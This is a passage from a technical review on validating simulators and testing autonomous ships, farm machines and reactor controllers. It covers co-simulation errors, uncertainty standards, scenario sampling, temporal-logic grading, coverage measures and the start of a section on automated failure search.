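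Shorter steps reduce the delay but take more computing. Steps that are too long can make the simulation unstable, which happened at about 0.059 seconds in one benchmark that Sadjina and colleagues describe. Where engineers divide the system matters too. In a model of one wheel of a car and its suspension, a poor division increased the average error almost tenfold. Sadjina and colleagues also split a controller that holds a ship in position into two models, so that they could swap either one. The extra delay made the controller hard to tune and sensitive to the step size, so they recombined the models. A crane and the hull it is bolted to are even harder to split, because each continuously pushes on the other, but they often come from different suppliers.

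Conservation of energy gives a check on these errors. When a generator model sends out a voltage and a consumer model returns a current, the power leaving one should equal the power entering the other. Holding the inputs constant between exchanges upsets this balance. Sadjina and colleagues calculate the leftover power, δP = −(P₁ + P₂), from the exchanged values alone, and use it to adjust the step size. In benchmarks this reduced the error by 93% or more in some cases. A small leftover shows that the models are well connected, but a hull model with the wrong drag could still pass this check.

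Most of this work relies on the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a free standard for packaging models. Each package is a ZIP file containing the code to run the model and a description of its inputs and outputs. For co-simulation, it also includes its own numerical solver. More than 230 tools support the format, according to the Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification*. Sitorus and colleagues use FMI to swap versions of a collision-avoidance system without rebuilding the test, which is useful when every retrained version needs testing again. Engineers still have to check that the connections make physical sense, because nothing in the numerical exchange itself prevents someone from connecting a force in kilonewtons to an input in newtons.

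A packaged model can also have hidden states, which are internal variables that affect its behaviour but don't appear among its outputs. A steering-gear model might track oil pressure without reporting it, so two runs that look identical from outside could diverge. Hidden states also make it hard to rewind the simulation. If one model detects a collision halfway through a step, the others may already have moved past it, and the simulation can return to that moment only if every model can save and restore its full state. Version 2.0 of FMI made this capability optional. The Modelica Association's *What are the new features of FMI 3.0?* explains that version 3.0 also allows a model to stop early at an event and to exchange values between communication points. These features help only if the supplier has built them in.

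### Comparing a prediction with a measurement

ASME V&V 20, a standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gives a way to judge whether a simulator matches a measurement. The comparison error is the simulated value S minus the measured value D:

E = S − D.

Neither value is exact, so the standard combines three uncertainties into a validation uncertainty. The first, u_num, comes from calculating in finite steps. The second, u_input, comes from values the simulator needs, such as the ship's load or the current on the day. The third, u_D, comes from the measurement. If they are independent,

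u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²).

Take an invented example. A simulator predicts that a ship will travel 400 m along its old course before it has turned through 90°, a distance called the advance. A trial measures 430 m. The three standard uncertainties are 5 m, 12 m and 10 m, so

E = 400 − 430 = −30 m

u_val = √(5² + 12² + 10²) = √269 ≈ 16.4 m.

The error in the model itself probably lies within E ± u_val, between −46 m and −14 m. Doubling the uncertainty, which gives about 95% coverage if the errors follow a normal distribution, widens the range to between −63 m and +3 m. The simulated ship very likely turns too sharply, although one trial doesn't quite rule out a model with no error. For collision avoidance, the worst end of the range matters most, because the real ship may need 63 m more than predicted. A ship that clears an obstacle ahead by 50 m in simulation may therefore hit it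 at sea.

The direction of a simulator's error also matters. Eisinger and colleagues call it a false positive when a simulator accepts a design that does not work in reality, and warn that field trials may not reveal the problem either. A simulated ship that turns more slowly than the real one would instead make a good system look bad, which wastes money but is less likely to hurt anyone.

Poor measurements make it easier for a simulator to appear correct. If the measurement uncertainty were 40 m instead of 10 m, u_val would be about 42 m. The trial would then be too imprecise to detect the 30 m error, and a careless assessor could call the simulator validated because the error fell within u_val. Assessors therefore need to decide before the trial how accurate the simulator has to be, and then make sure u_val is small enough to test for that accuracy.

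Checking a simulator against a real ship is difficult. *Uncertainty of Sea Trials Results*, which analyses turning circles by the research vessel Gunnerus, found that repeated trials can give highly uncertain results even in fairly calm conditions. Shipyards normally perform each standard manoeuvre only once, so they cannot see how much the results vary. *Uncertainty of full-scale manoeuvring trial results estimated using a simulation model* (2017) estimates the variation more cheaply by simulating the trial many times with randomly varied conditions. The study compared its estimates with repeated tests of a small research vessel. Without such a comparison, the method is partly circular, because a model that underestimates the effect of wind also underestimates how much wind disturbs the measurement.

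### Ship models against tanks and voyages

Many ship simulators have never been compared directly with the ships they represent. Researchers often check a fast model against a detailed simulation and the detailed simulation against a small physical model in a tank, then assume that the physical model behaves like the ship. Suárez, Berndt and Abdel-Maksoud (2026), in *Regularized Machine Learning for System Identification of Ship Free-Running Manoeuvres*, did the first two checks for a 320 m tanker, a standard test case in ship research. They calculated the water flow around the hull in detail and compared the results with tests on a freely moving 7 m model, built at 1:45.7 scale. Distances in the table are at full scale. Tactical diameter is how far the ship has moved sideways by the time it has turned 180°, and overshoot is how far it keeps swinging after the rudder reverses in a zigzag.

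| Manoeuvre | Measure | Simulated | Model test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to port | Advance | 897 m | 985 m | −8.9% |
| Turn to port | Tactical diameter | 873 m | 986 m | −11.5% |
| Turn to starboard | Advance | 951 m | 989 m | −3.8% |
| Turn to starboard | Tactical diameter | 990 m | 1,072 m | −7.6% |
| 20° zigzag | First overshoot | 16.9° | 14.2° | +19.0% |
| 20° zigzag | Second overshoot | 13.3° | 15.4° | −13.6% |

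The simulated tanker turns to port in 88 m less than the model test implies. Suárez and colleagues call the agreement satisfactory, given their coarse grid and simplified propeller, and it may be for comparing hull designs. For collision avoidance, the error is dangerous because the real ship could need more room to turn than the simulator predicts.

Each detailed simulation took 30 to 60 hours on a computing cluster, far too long to simulate thousands of encounters, so Suárez and colleagues fitted a much faster set of equations to the results. A version with 68 coefficients almost perfectly reproduced the zigzag manoeuvre it was fitted to, but predicted a turning circle badly. A version with 32 coefficients matched the zigzag slightly less well but predicted the turn much better. The larger version contained huge opposing forces that cancelled during the zigzag but not during the turn. A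 close match to the data used for fitting is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate, and developers need to check it on manoeuvres they did not use to fit it.

With enough zigzag data, the smaller version predicted the port turn with an average error of 3.6% relative to the detailed simulation. The detailed simulation itself differed from the tank model by up to 11.5%. The two errors may add up or partly cancel, and only comparing the smaller version directly with the tank model would show which.

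Researchers have paid less attention to the last step, from tank model to ship. Tank tests usually scale speed so that the waves have the right proportions, but then friction does not scale correctly. At a scale of 1:45.7, the model's Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the flow, is about 300 times lower than the ship's. Choi et al. (2025), in *Numerical analysis on the scale effect*, report that most studies of scale effects concern a ship's resistance, and fewer concern how it manoeuvres.

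*Towards Real-World Validation of a Physics-Based Ship Motion Prediction Model* (2025) first compares the model's simulated tracks by eye with those of an older model, which researchers had checked against scale-model trials. It then compares the new model's predictions with recorded voyages. Voyage data reflect real wind, loading and wear, but ordinary voyages contain few of the hard turns that matter most in a near-collision.

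In *Traceable Virtual Sea Trials in the Marine Robotics Unity Simulator* (2026), a simulated unmanned boat passed the International Maritime Organization's zigzag criteria, overshooting by about half a degree against limits of 10° or more. The simulated boat steers well, but only measurements of a real boat can show whether the real one does too.

### Simulated cameras, radar and lidar

A simulator used to test a learned detector can also be wrong about what the sensors record. The orchard machine's simulator may have the right mass, brakes and slope and still produce images in which people are easier to see than in a real orchard. Glare, motion blur and dirty lenses degrade real camera images. Lidar detects dust and rain as well as people. Marine radar picks up waves, and reflections can make it show ships that aren't there. Piotrowski and colleagues ask for sensor models that include delays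 and both random and systematic failures, and note that position reports can also get lost when many ships transmit at once.

A simulator can be checked by recording a real scene, rebuilding it in the simulator with people and obstacles in the same places, and running the same detector on both. Comparing the pictures by eye isn't enough, because a neural network may react to textures or noise that people ignore. Suppose the detector misses a person in 40 of 1,000 real frames and in 40 of the 1,000 rebuilt ones, but only five of the real frames it misses are also missed in their rebuilt versions. The simulator has then reproduced the miss rate but not the causes of the misses. It would be a poor guide to which conditions are dangerous, and the two rates might differ widely in another orchard.

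Testers also need to compare how often several misses occur in a row in the simulator and on the real machine, because a simulator that makes errors at random will make such runs look much rarer than they are. They should then compare the results that matter for safety, such as how far the machine is from the person when it stops.

If developers trained the detector on images from the same simulator that the assessors use, it may have learned the simulator's peculiarities, such as unnaturally sharp edges around people, and will then do better in the test than in the field. The best protection is to test the detector on real images that developers did not use in training.

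### What the credibility standards ask for

Credibility standards set out how much checking a simulator needs for a particular decision. In the mid-2010s, however, *State of the art document on Validation of simulation models*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, found that maritime simulation still had no good description of how to validate a ship-handling model.

DNV's *Assurance of simulation models* (2021) is a recommended practice from the Norwegian classification society, which inspects and certifies ships. It sets a required confidence level based on the risk of using the simulator for a given purpose. Assessors then compare this level with the maturity of the model's supplier and check whether the model's concept suits the purpose, whether the code implements the concept correctly, and whether the results match reality. The practice covers models built from physical laws.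 A separate DNV document covers models fitted to data, so a simulator that combines a physics-based hull model with a learned camera model would probably need both.

Eisinger and colleagues, who work at DNV, argue that nobody can estimate the probability that a simulation model will fail. They therefore rate how uncertain the model is, considering factors such as its size, complexity and novelty, and combine the result with the consequences of what they call "the model fooling the user". DNV's *Accuracy and assurance in co-simulations* gives the resulting confidence levels, where a higher number requires more assurance work:

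| Uncertainty about the model | Minor consequence | Significant | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 3 | 4 | Not trusted |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One simulator can therefore have several ratings. If a collision would be catastrophic, a well-tested hull model might require level 3 for calm water, but it would not be trusted at all for storms if it had never been compared with real storm data. DNV also wants developers to state the valid range of inputs and how the model signals that it is operating outside this range.

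A digital twin is a model of one particular asset, kept up to date with measurements from it. DNV (2023) adds requirements for operating and maintaining the twin, and for the organisation that runs it. These requirements matter because assets change. When a ship's hull collects barnacles or a yard fits a new propeller, a twin that used to match the ship no longer does.

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS, 2024) likewise adjusts the amount of checking to how critical the simulator is. NASA developed its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It addresses similar issues but grades several kinds of evidence separately on a scale from 0 to 4, including validation, the quality of the input data, the treatment of uncertainty, and how sensitive the results are to changes in the inputs. A simulator with excellent code but guessed inputs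 would show a separate grade for each, rather than an average that hides the weak inputs. Anyone presenting results must also tell the decision-maker how uncertain the results are and about any use of the simulator outside its stated limits.

### Storms, damage and accidents

Comparing a simulator with the real asset in ordinary conditions tests only the parts of the simulator that matter in those conditions. Suppose one simulator calculates the force resisting a ship's sideways drift as v, the drift speed in suitable units, and another calculates it as v + 0.02v³. At v = 1 they differ by 2%, which few sea trials could detect. At v = 6 they differ by 72%, but running more trials near v = 1 would not show which simulator is more accurate.

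The same thing happened in the tanker study. Some of the fitted coefficients, including ones that multiply the cube of the rudder angle or the turning rate, never settled on a stable value because the zigzag hardly depended on them. Suárez and colleagues consider this harmless as long as the simulated manoeuvres don't depend on those terms more strongly than the zigzag did, though an extreme manoeuvre may. Their simulations also assume calm, deep water. In a heavy sea the rudder and propeller may come partly out of the water, and calm-water tests don't cover this.

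Damage changes the asset itself. A flooded compartment makes a ship heavier and tilts it, and a worn brake may work normally until it gets hot. Engineers can safely measure the effects of some faults on the real asset, for example by limiting the rudder to half its normal speed or driving a work machine with worn tyres on a wet slope, but they can't deliberately flood a ferry in traffic.

Scaled experiments help to fill this gap. *A Ship Manoeuvring Desktop Simulator for Developing and Validating Automatic Control Algorithms* (2023) points out that crews at sea need luck or patience to get the weather they want, whereas a tank can produce waves and wind on demand, though at high cost. Engineers can expose a ship model to a storm that the real ship might meet once in its life, and they can also flood the model. The friction error remains, so these tests are most informative where waves and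 weight dominate.

Reactors need such experiments even more. In normal operation, the cooling water in a pressurised water reactor stays almost entirely liquid. If a pipe breaks, the pressure drops, the water boils, and steam and liquid move at different speeds. The computer programs that predict this (thermal-hydraulic codes) rely on equations that normal plant data hardly test, so years of agreement with plant data during load-following are little evidence that the codes can predict an accident. Engineers therefore check the codes against measurements from test facilities that use electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

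Japan's Large Scale Test Facility reproduces a pressurised water reactor at full height but 1/48 of its volume. The full height preserves the pressure differences that drive water around the plant when the pumps stop. But its heaters supply only about 14% of full power at that scale, so it can't reproduce the first moments of an accident, before the reactor's heat has fallen to that level. Its smaller vessels also lose relatively more heat through their walls. Engineers can look for such distortions by running matching tests in facilities of different sizes. If a simulation code's error grows with facility size, its predictions for the full plant need a larger margin.

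These limits matter more when engineers use automated searches to find failures, because the searches push the simulator towards its least tested conditions. A collision that appears only in waves twice as high as any used for validation may be real, or it may come from a faulty wave model. Engineers can recreate that case in a tank or with a more detailed simulation before they change the controller. If the search finds no collision in such waves, an error in the wave model could still be hiding one, and engineers have no specific case to recreate.

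## Choosing test scenarios and measuring coverage

A simulator can run any encounter that testers describe, so they have to choose which ones are worth running. They start from the operational design domain and work down to exact numbers. Nakashima (2024), in *A Practical Methodology for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Navigation Systems*, borrows three levels of detail from automated driving. A functional scenario describes an event in words, such as another ship appearing suddenly on a crossing course. A logical scenario adds the quantities that can vary and their ranges, such as a speed between 8 and 12 knots. A concrete scenario, which the simulator runs, gives each quantity a single value.

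### Where scenarios come from

Hazard analysis can supply scenarios that nobody has recorded yet. Nakashima uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for ways that control can go wrong even when every part works as designed. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each order and what feedback comes back.
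3. For each order, ask when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it at all, to give it too early or too late, or to end it too soon or hold it too long.
4. Work out what could cause each of these unsafe orders.

The orchard machine's controller is unsafe if it doesn't order braking when a person is in the row, or if it ends the order while that person is still bending down in front of the wheels. For the fourth step, Nakashima looks for false assumptions in the controller, such as that a sensor reading is correct or that an actuator has done its job. The controller might treat an empty reading from a dusty lidar as an empty row, or assume that the brakes are holding on wet grass when they are slipping. Testers now know to vary dust, wetness, slope and posture, though the analysis gives no probability for any of them.

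Recorded traffic shows what ships do in practice. Most large ships broadcast their position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026), in *JaxNaviSim*, turned about 141 million of these reports, from more than 30,000 vessels in the Singapore Strait, into simulated navigation tasks. The reports are about three minutes apart, and the simulator fills the gaps with straight lines, which can flatten a sharp turn. Bolbot, Gkerekos and Theotokatos (2021), in *Ships traffic encounter scenarios generation using sampling and clustering techniques*, point out two larger limitations. Records contain only past encounters, and they often omit sailing boats and fast leisure craft, which need not carry AIS.

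Experts also write standard cases. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) tests a controller on two encounters adapted from the Imazu benchmark, a commonly used set of ship encounters. One has a single oncoming ship, the other adds a ship crossing from starboard, and both take place near shallow water. The controller stayed more than 550 m from the other ships. Cases like these make it easy to compare controllers and catch crude errors. However, a controller that passes a test at one crossing angle may fail at a slightly different one, so Nakashima argues that representative cases need to be combined with tests across continuous ranges of variables such as crossing angle.

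### Sampling the ranges

The obvious way to cover a set of ranges is to test every combination on a grid. Suppose the ship's test has ten factors, including the other ship's speed and bearing, the visibility and the wind, with five levels each. The grid has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one second per run, testing them all would take 113 days on one processor. A hardware test bench that runs half-hour encounters in real time would need about 557 years.

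Pairwise testing only requires every pair of values from different factors to appear in at least one run. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations in total. One run covers 45 of them, so the theoretical minimum is 25 runs. A well-designed set of runs, called a covering array, has a few dozen.

Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose the orchard machine overlooks a person only when the person is crouching, the sun is low and the lens is dusty. Ten factors with five levels each have 15,000 combinations of three values, and a set of 40 runs can include at most 4,800 of them. The set may contain crouching with low sun, crouching with dust, and low sun with dust, but never all three. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 125 runs and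 can still miss failures that need four conditions. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies covering arrays only to the most influential factors, which saves runs if the testers have correctly judged which factors those are. Failures that occur only between the tested levels of a factor also go undetected.

Other sampling methods avoid fixed levels. Latin hypercube sampling divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are runs and samples each slice once, so 100 runs test 100 different speeds instead of the grid's five. A Sobol sequence is a fixed list of points in which each new point tends to fall in a gap between earlier ones, so testers can add runs without starting again.

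Bolbot and colleagues drew 10,000 Sobol samples of encounters in which a 75 m cargo ship meets a sailing boat and a high-speed craft, varying 18 parameters, including positions, speeds, waves and wind. These samples cover only a small share of the possible combinations, since even two values per parameter would give 262,144. They then kept only encounters in which another vessel was less than a nautical mile away and would enter the ship's safety zone within ten minutes. This filter assumes that every vessel keeps a steady course, so it discards encounters that become dangerous only if the collision-avoidance system makes a wrong turn, an error that tests should catch.

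To shorten the list further, Bolbot and colleagues grouped the remaining encounters by measures of risk, such as closeness and room to manoeuvre, and chose one from each group. They acknowledge that other measures would produce different groups and tests. Nakashima adds that nobody has yet shown these measures to be valid.

Testers also have to decide how to divide their runs between kinds of scenario. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares giving every kind an equal share with sampling them as often as they occur in real use. Suppose there are 1,000 runs, 20 kinds of scenario, and a controller that fails only when ships cross in fog. Equal shares give fog crossings 50 runs. Realistic sampling gives them ten if they make up 1% of real encounters and 200 if they make up 20%, so equal shares are more likely to find the failure in the first case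 and less likely in the second. Testers who use equal shares need to reweight their results by real-world frequency to estimate a failure rate.

### Grading the runs

Nobody can watch 10,000 simulated encounters, so testers need requirements that a computer can check. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. It combines simple comparisons, such as "the distance is at least 200 m", with the words *and*, *or*, *not*, *always* and *eventually*. A requirement to keep 200 m away throughout a run of length T becomes

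φ = □[0,T] (d(t) ≥ 200),

where d(t) is the distance in metres at time t and □ means "always".

The robustness score shows by how much a run met or broke the requirement. For a comparison d ≥ c, the score at each moment is d − c. *Always* takes the smallest score over the period and *eventually* takes the largest. *And* takes the smaller of two scores, *or* takes the larger, and *not* reverses the sign. For the requirement above,

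ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 200).

If the distances during a run are 1,400, 800, 350, 230, 410 and 900 m, then ρ = 230 − 200 = 30 m and the ship passes the test. A ship could also pass by turning away from every encounter, so testers may also require it to eventually come within 100 m of its destination. If it gets no closer than 180 m, its score for that requirement is 100 − 180 = −80. The combined score is the smaller of 30 and −80, so the run fails.

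The score can be wrong if the simulator records positions too infrequently. Two ships passing at a relative speed of 30 knots move 154 m relative to each other in ten seconds. If the simulator records positions every ten seconds, the smallest recorded distance could be 205 m when the true one was 190 m, and a failure would be scored as a pass.

The same method works for the reactor that follows demand. The score is the smallest value of 5 − |Δ(t)| during the run, where Δ(t) is the deviation of the power tilt from its reference, in percentage points. Two versions of the controller may both pass all 1,000 test runs even though the worst score drops from 1.2 in the first to 0.1 in the second, and a count of passes would not show this loss of margin.

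### Putting the collision regulations into formulas

The international collision regulations, known as COLREGs, are much harder to put in this form because they were written for people. A ship that has to give way must act in "ample time", and its turn must be "readily apparent" to the other ship. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) notes that this wording is deliberately flexible so that the rules fit many situations. Testers still can't leave the rules out. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the regulations were the largest contributing factor.

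*Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic* (Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues at DNV, 2025) replaces each vague phrase with something measurable. A "readily apparent" action needs a minimum change of course or speed, and if the ship makes several small changes, only the first counts. For "ample time", the paper draws a long region around each ship, which grows with the ship's speed, and requires that the two regions never overlap.

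Rule 17 took the most work. It applies to the stand-on vessel, which has right of way. This vessel must first keep its course and speed, then may act if the other ship does not give way, and finally must act to avoid a collision. Pedersen and colleagues turn these stages into regions based on the time left before a collision. In their test, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once that time falls to about seven minutes, and must never let it fall below two.

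Formalising one rule can also create a conflict with another. An earlier formalisation by Krasowski and Althoff gave the stand-on rule the lowest priority, so if the other ship's change of course made a stand-on ship the give-way vessel, the stand-on ship would switch to giving way. Pedersen and colleagues object that this can conflict with Rule 13(d), under which an overtaking ship remains the overtaking ship until it is past and clear, however the angle between the ships changes.

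They tried their formulas on one encounter with three ships. The ship under test meets one vessel head-on and must turn to starboard for it. At the same time, another vessel crosses from port, for which the ship should keep its course. Neither of the other vessels gives way. The table compares a plain starboard turn with a full circle followed by a starboard turn. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the ship broke the rule.

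| Rule | Towards | Plain turn | Circle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, action to avoid collision | Head-on ship | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 14, head-on situation | Head-on ship | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 2, responsibility | Crossing ship | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| 8, action to avoid collision | Crossing ship | −0.13 | 0.01 |
| 17, stand-on vessel | Crossing ship | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain turn brought the ship too close to the crossing vessel, so the low scores make sense. The full circle less obviously deserves a perfect score under a rule about keeping course and speed. The formula permits a manoeuvre once the other ship is close enough, but a navigator on that ship might find a circle confusing. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the size and shape of the regions, which they plan to adjust using recorded traffic, interviews with navigators, and past accidents.

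### Predicting the scenarios nobody has run

Each simulation gives a score for one point in a continuous range. Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, estimate the scores in between. A Gaussian process is a statistical model which assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. For an untested scenario x, it gives a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x):

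μ(x) = kᵀK⁻¹ρ

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k.

Here ρ lists the scores so far, K contains the assumed covariance between each pair of tested scenarios, and k contains the covariance between x and each of them. These formulas assume an average score of zero before any tests and no random noise in the simulations. The covariance comes from a formula called a kernel. Nakashima uses one that Torben and colleagues had already applied to ship collisions:

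k(x, x′) = s²(1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) e^(−√5 r).

The number s is the standard deviation before any tests, and r is the distance between the two scenarios after dividing each factor by its own length scale. A short length scale means the score can change quickly with that factor.

In an invented example, the only factor is the other ship's speed, s is 100 m and the length scale is 2 knots. A run at 10 knots scored 60 m. At 10.22 knots the correlation with that run is 0.99, so the model predicts 59 m with a standard deviation of 14 m. A score 2.33 standard deviations below the prediction is still about 26 m, so under the model, this untested scenario has at least a 99% chance of passing. At 11.1 knots the correlation is 0.8 and the prediction is 48 m, but the standard deviation is 60 m. The same lower limit is then −92 m, so testers need another run nearby.

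The method of Torben and colleagues repeats this reasoning over the whole range:

1. Write the requirement in STL and choose which parameters to vary and how far.
2. Run some simulations and calculate their robustness scores.
3. Fit the Gaussian process and predict the score, with its uncertainty, everywhere in the range.
4. Run the simulation next where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high, and add the result to the data.
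5. Stop with a failure if a run breaks the requirement. Stop with a pass once the whole range meets the requirement at the chosen confidence level. Otherwise, return to step 3.

Their case study tested a collision-avoidance system for a small high-speed vessel against requirements to keep a safe distance, complete the mission and follow the COLREGs. The method completed verification in feasible time and found failures that they judged testers would struggle to find by hand or by brute force.

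In Nakashima's case study, the results depended on the assumed sensor accuracy. A crossing ship appears suddenly, and the two ships will collide one nautical mile ahead unless the ship under test gives way. Only the other ship's speed (8 to 12 knots) and the angle at which it appears (67.5° to 168.75°) vary. Nakashima ran 200 Sobol samples and required the 0.5th percentile of the predicted distance between the ships to stay above 100 m. With perfect sensing, the ships kept a safe distance over most of the range, and they came closest when the other ship was fast and appeared at a small angle. After Nakashima added a small random error to the measured angle, several cases below 90° failed. Nakashima would treat these as outside the operational design domain and provide a fallback for them, such as human supervision.

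The 0.5% limit applies to each scenario separately, so the chance that the true distance falls below the distance limit somewhere in the range is higher. It also depends on the score changing smoothly. The simplified collision-avoidance system in the ship study by Sitorus and colleagues handles dangerous ships one at a time, in order of priority. If a small change in distance changes the order, the ship may turn the other way and the score may jump. When all the tested points lie on one side of such a jump, the fitted length scale will probably be too long, and the model will give low uncertainty for scenarios it predicts badly. More runs help only if some of them fall on the other side. Testers who mainly want to find failures can use other search methods, including learned adversaries, that don't try to cover the whole range.

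### Traffic that reacts

Nakashima points out that Torben and colleagues' method also does not consider decisions by other ships. In most simulators, other ships keep a steady course or follow a planned track. Real crews react, and sometimes two crews' reactions cancel out, as when two pedestrians step the same way in a corridor.

Ishii and Tamaru (2026), in *Incorporating Probabilistic Mutual Interactions in Simulation-Based Safety Evaluation*, modelled how ships react to each other, using a week of AIS data from off eastern Japan. The data covered ships at least 80 m long that were meeting head-on or nearly head-on. Ships that both make the required turn to starboard pass port to port, but in 36% of the 821,972 samples the ships passed starboard to starboard. The model first estimates the probability of passing on each side from the current geometry, the ships' lengths and the speed. The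 average ship has a 34% chance of passing starboard to starboard if the point of potential collision lies dead ahead, and a 60% chance if it lies 0.2 nautical miles to starboard. The model then draws a passing distance from a probability distribution, and the simulated ship takes the action that comes closest to achieving it.

The part of the model that predicts the side was right for about 91% of the test samples. This figure may be too high, because Ishii and Tamaru divided the samples at random. Two snapshots of the same encounter, taken 30 seconds apart, could therefore be split between the training and test data.

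Ishii and Tamaru then ran 100,000 trials from one starting position, with the ships five nautical miles apart and slightly offset to starboard. Some runs became dangerous because one ship turned to port and the other to starboard, which kept them on a collision course. This could not have happened if the target ship had kept to a fixed track. They don't report how often it happened, and a rate for this starting position would not apply to other encounters.

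The simulator by Pham and colleagues offers two kinds of traffic. Replayed ships follow their recorded tracks and do not react, so they may turn to avoid a ship that is no longer there. In self-play, learned programs steer all the ships and react to one another. These programs reached most destinations but collided in 20% to 45% of episodes, far more often than real crews do, so a test against them would not represent normal traffic. Pham and colleagues leave rule-based reactive ships, such as those in the *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), for future work. Such ships would be more predictable but would not make the improper port turns found in the Japanese data unless someone added them.

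### What human testers still do

With automatic scenarios, automatic grading and simulated traffic, a person no longer has to judge every run. Vasanthan and colleagues argue that experienced testers are still needed to set up the process, examine its results, spot-check individual runs and add their own cases, for example from documented accidents. Testers are also most likely to question a perfect score given to a ship that sailed in a circle. The argument is based on experience and earlier research, not on an experiment comparing tests with and without experienced testers.

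Spot checks can easily miss grading errors. If the grading program wrongly passes 1% of runs, a tester who reviews 50 random runs has only about a 40% chance of seeing even one mistake, and needs to review 299 for a 95% chance. Reviewing the runs with the lowest scores is a good way to study near misses, but it will not reveal a dangerous run that the program scored highly. Testers can find more of these runs if they ignore the score and look for odd behaviour, such as full circles, repeated changes of course or very long detours.

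Vasanthan and colleagues also point out that current rules require shipowners and suppliers to consider design changes but do not explicitly require new software tests after an update. Testers can rerun a fixed set of scenarios after each update and compare the scores. But if developers tune every new version on the same set, good scores gradually become weaker evidence of how the system will perform in other scenarios, so testers need to withhold some scenarios from developers.

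### Does high coverage mean safety?

Coverage gives a number for how much of a defined set the tests have exercised. *WM-Cov* (2026), a study of driving simulation, calculates it for one factor as the number of permitted levels that appear in the tests divided by the number of permitted levels. It then combines these figures with coverage of pairs:

Cov = α Σ w_d Cov_d + (1 − α) Cov_pair,

where Cov_d is the coverage of factor d, the weights w_d add up to 1, and α sets the balance between single factors and pairs. If α is 0.5 and the tests include every single level but only 40% of the pairs, the result is 70%. The combined figure does not show which pairs are missing.

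The result depends heavily on what testers decide to count:

| Coverage measure | What it counts | How the orchard machine could score 100% and still be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Values or combinations of values | Every level of dust and light appears, but never with a crouching person |
| Situation | Kinds of starting situation, including how others may behave | Each kind has one run, in which the person happens to be easy to see |
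| Requirement | Written requirements with adequate tests | No requirement mentions people lying down |
| Hazard | Identified hazards, or the malfunctions behind them | Nobody thought of a child climbing onto the machine |

Requirement coverage is the most common coverage measure in research on self-driving vehicles. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found it in 12 of 26 publications. Eight used scenario coverage, which counts fixed sequences of events, and six used situation coverage.

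Testers could achieve full parameter coverage of a reactor controller by trying every power level and every permitted rate of change. But if each run started after days of steady power, none would test a rise in demand several hours after a power reduction, when xenon has built up. Situation coverage would include this case if testers made recent power history part of the starting situation.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, tested whether higher coverage finds more faults. They planted seven faults in the software of a simulated car and divided its possible road situations into 216 classes, using three distances with six levels each. One method ran only maps that filled a new class, and it covered about 80% of the classes. The other ran random maps for the same computing time and covered 36%. The first method was only very slightly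 better at finding faults. Doubling a coverage figure therefore need not make a test much better. Situation coverage may still be useful for other faults, since the planted ones were easy to trigger and may have had little to do with the three distances.

*Silent Success* (2026) reports a study of ordinary software in which Inozemtseva and Holmes examined 31,000 sets of tests for five Java programs. After they allowed for the number of tests in each set, code coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with the ability to find faults. In *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), simulated road users that moved at random achieved high situation coverage just by doing something different each time. When there were few road users, those that made more deliberate decisions covered fewer situations but produced more interesting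 tests.

A scenario also counts as covered once someone has run it, whether or not the system passed. A single pass proves little if results vary within a class, as a detector's results do with different people and lighting. By the zero-failure formula, one random run without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the failure probability in that class is below 95%. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 random runs per class, all without a failure, or 12,744 runs for all 216 classes in the car experiment.

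A low coverage figure is easier to interpret than a high one. If none of the tests includes fog, for example, the testers can add some that do, or the operator can keep the ship in port when fog is forecast.

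## Automated search for failures

An automated search uses the result of each simulation to choose the next, concentrating test runs where the system comes closest to failing rather than spreading them across a range of conditions, as coverage methods do. Engineers run these searches for different purposes, and a result that is useful for one purpose can be misleading for another.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure, or the failure rate

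*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines three aims using the same symbols. The sequence of disturbances in one run is x, which covers everything outside the system that the search may vary, such as gusts, sensor noise and the turns of other ships. The probability density of that sequence in real use is p(x), the resulting behaviour is f(x), and the requirement is ψ.

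- Falsification looks for any x for which f(x) breaks ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis looks for the x with the highest p(x) among those for which f(x) breaks ψ.
- Failure probability estimation calculates the expected share of runs that break ψ when x follows p(x).

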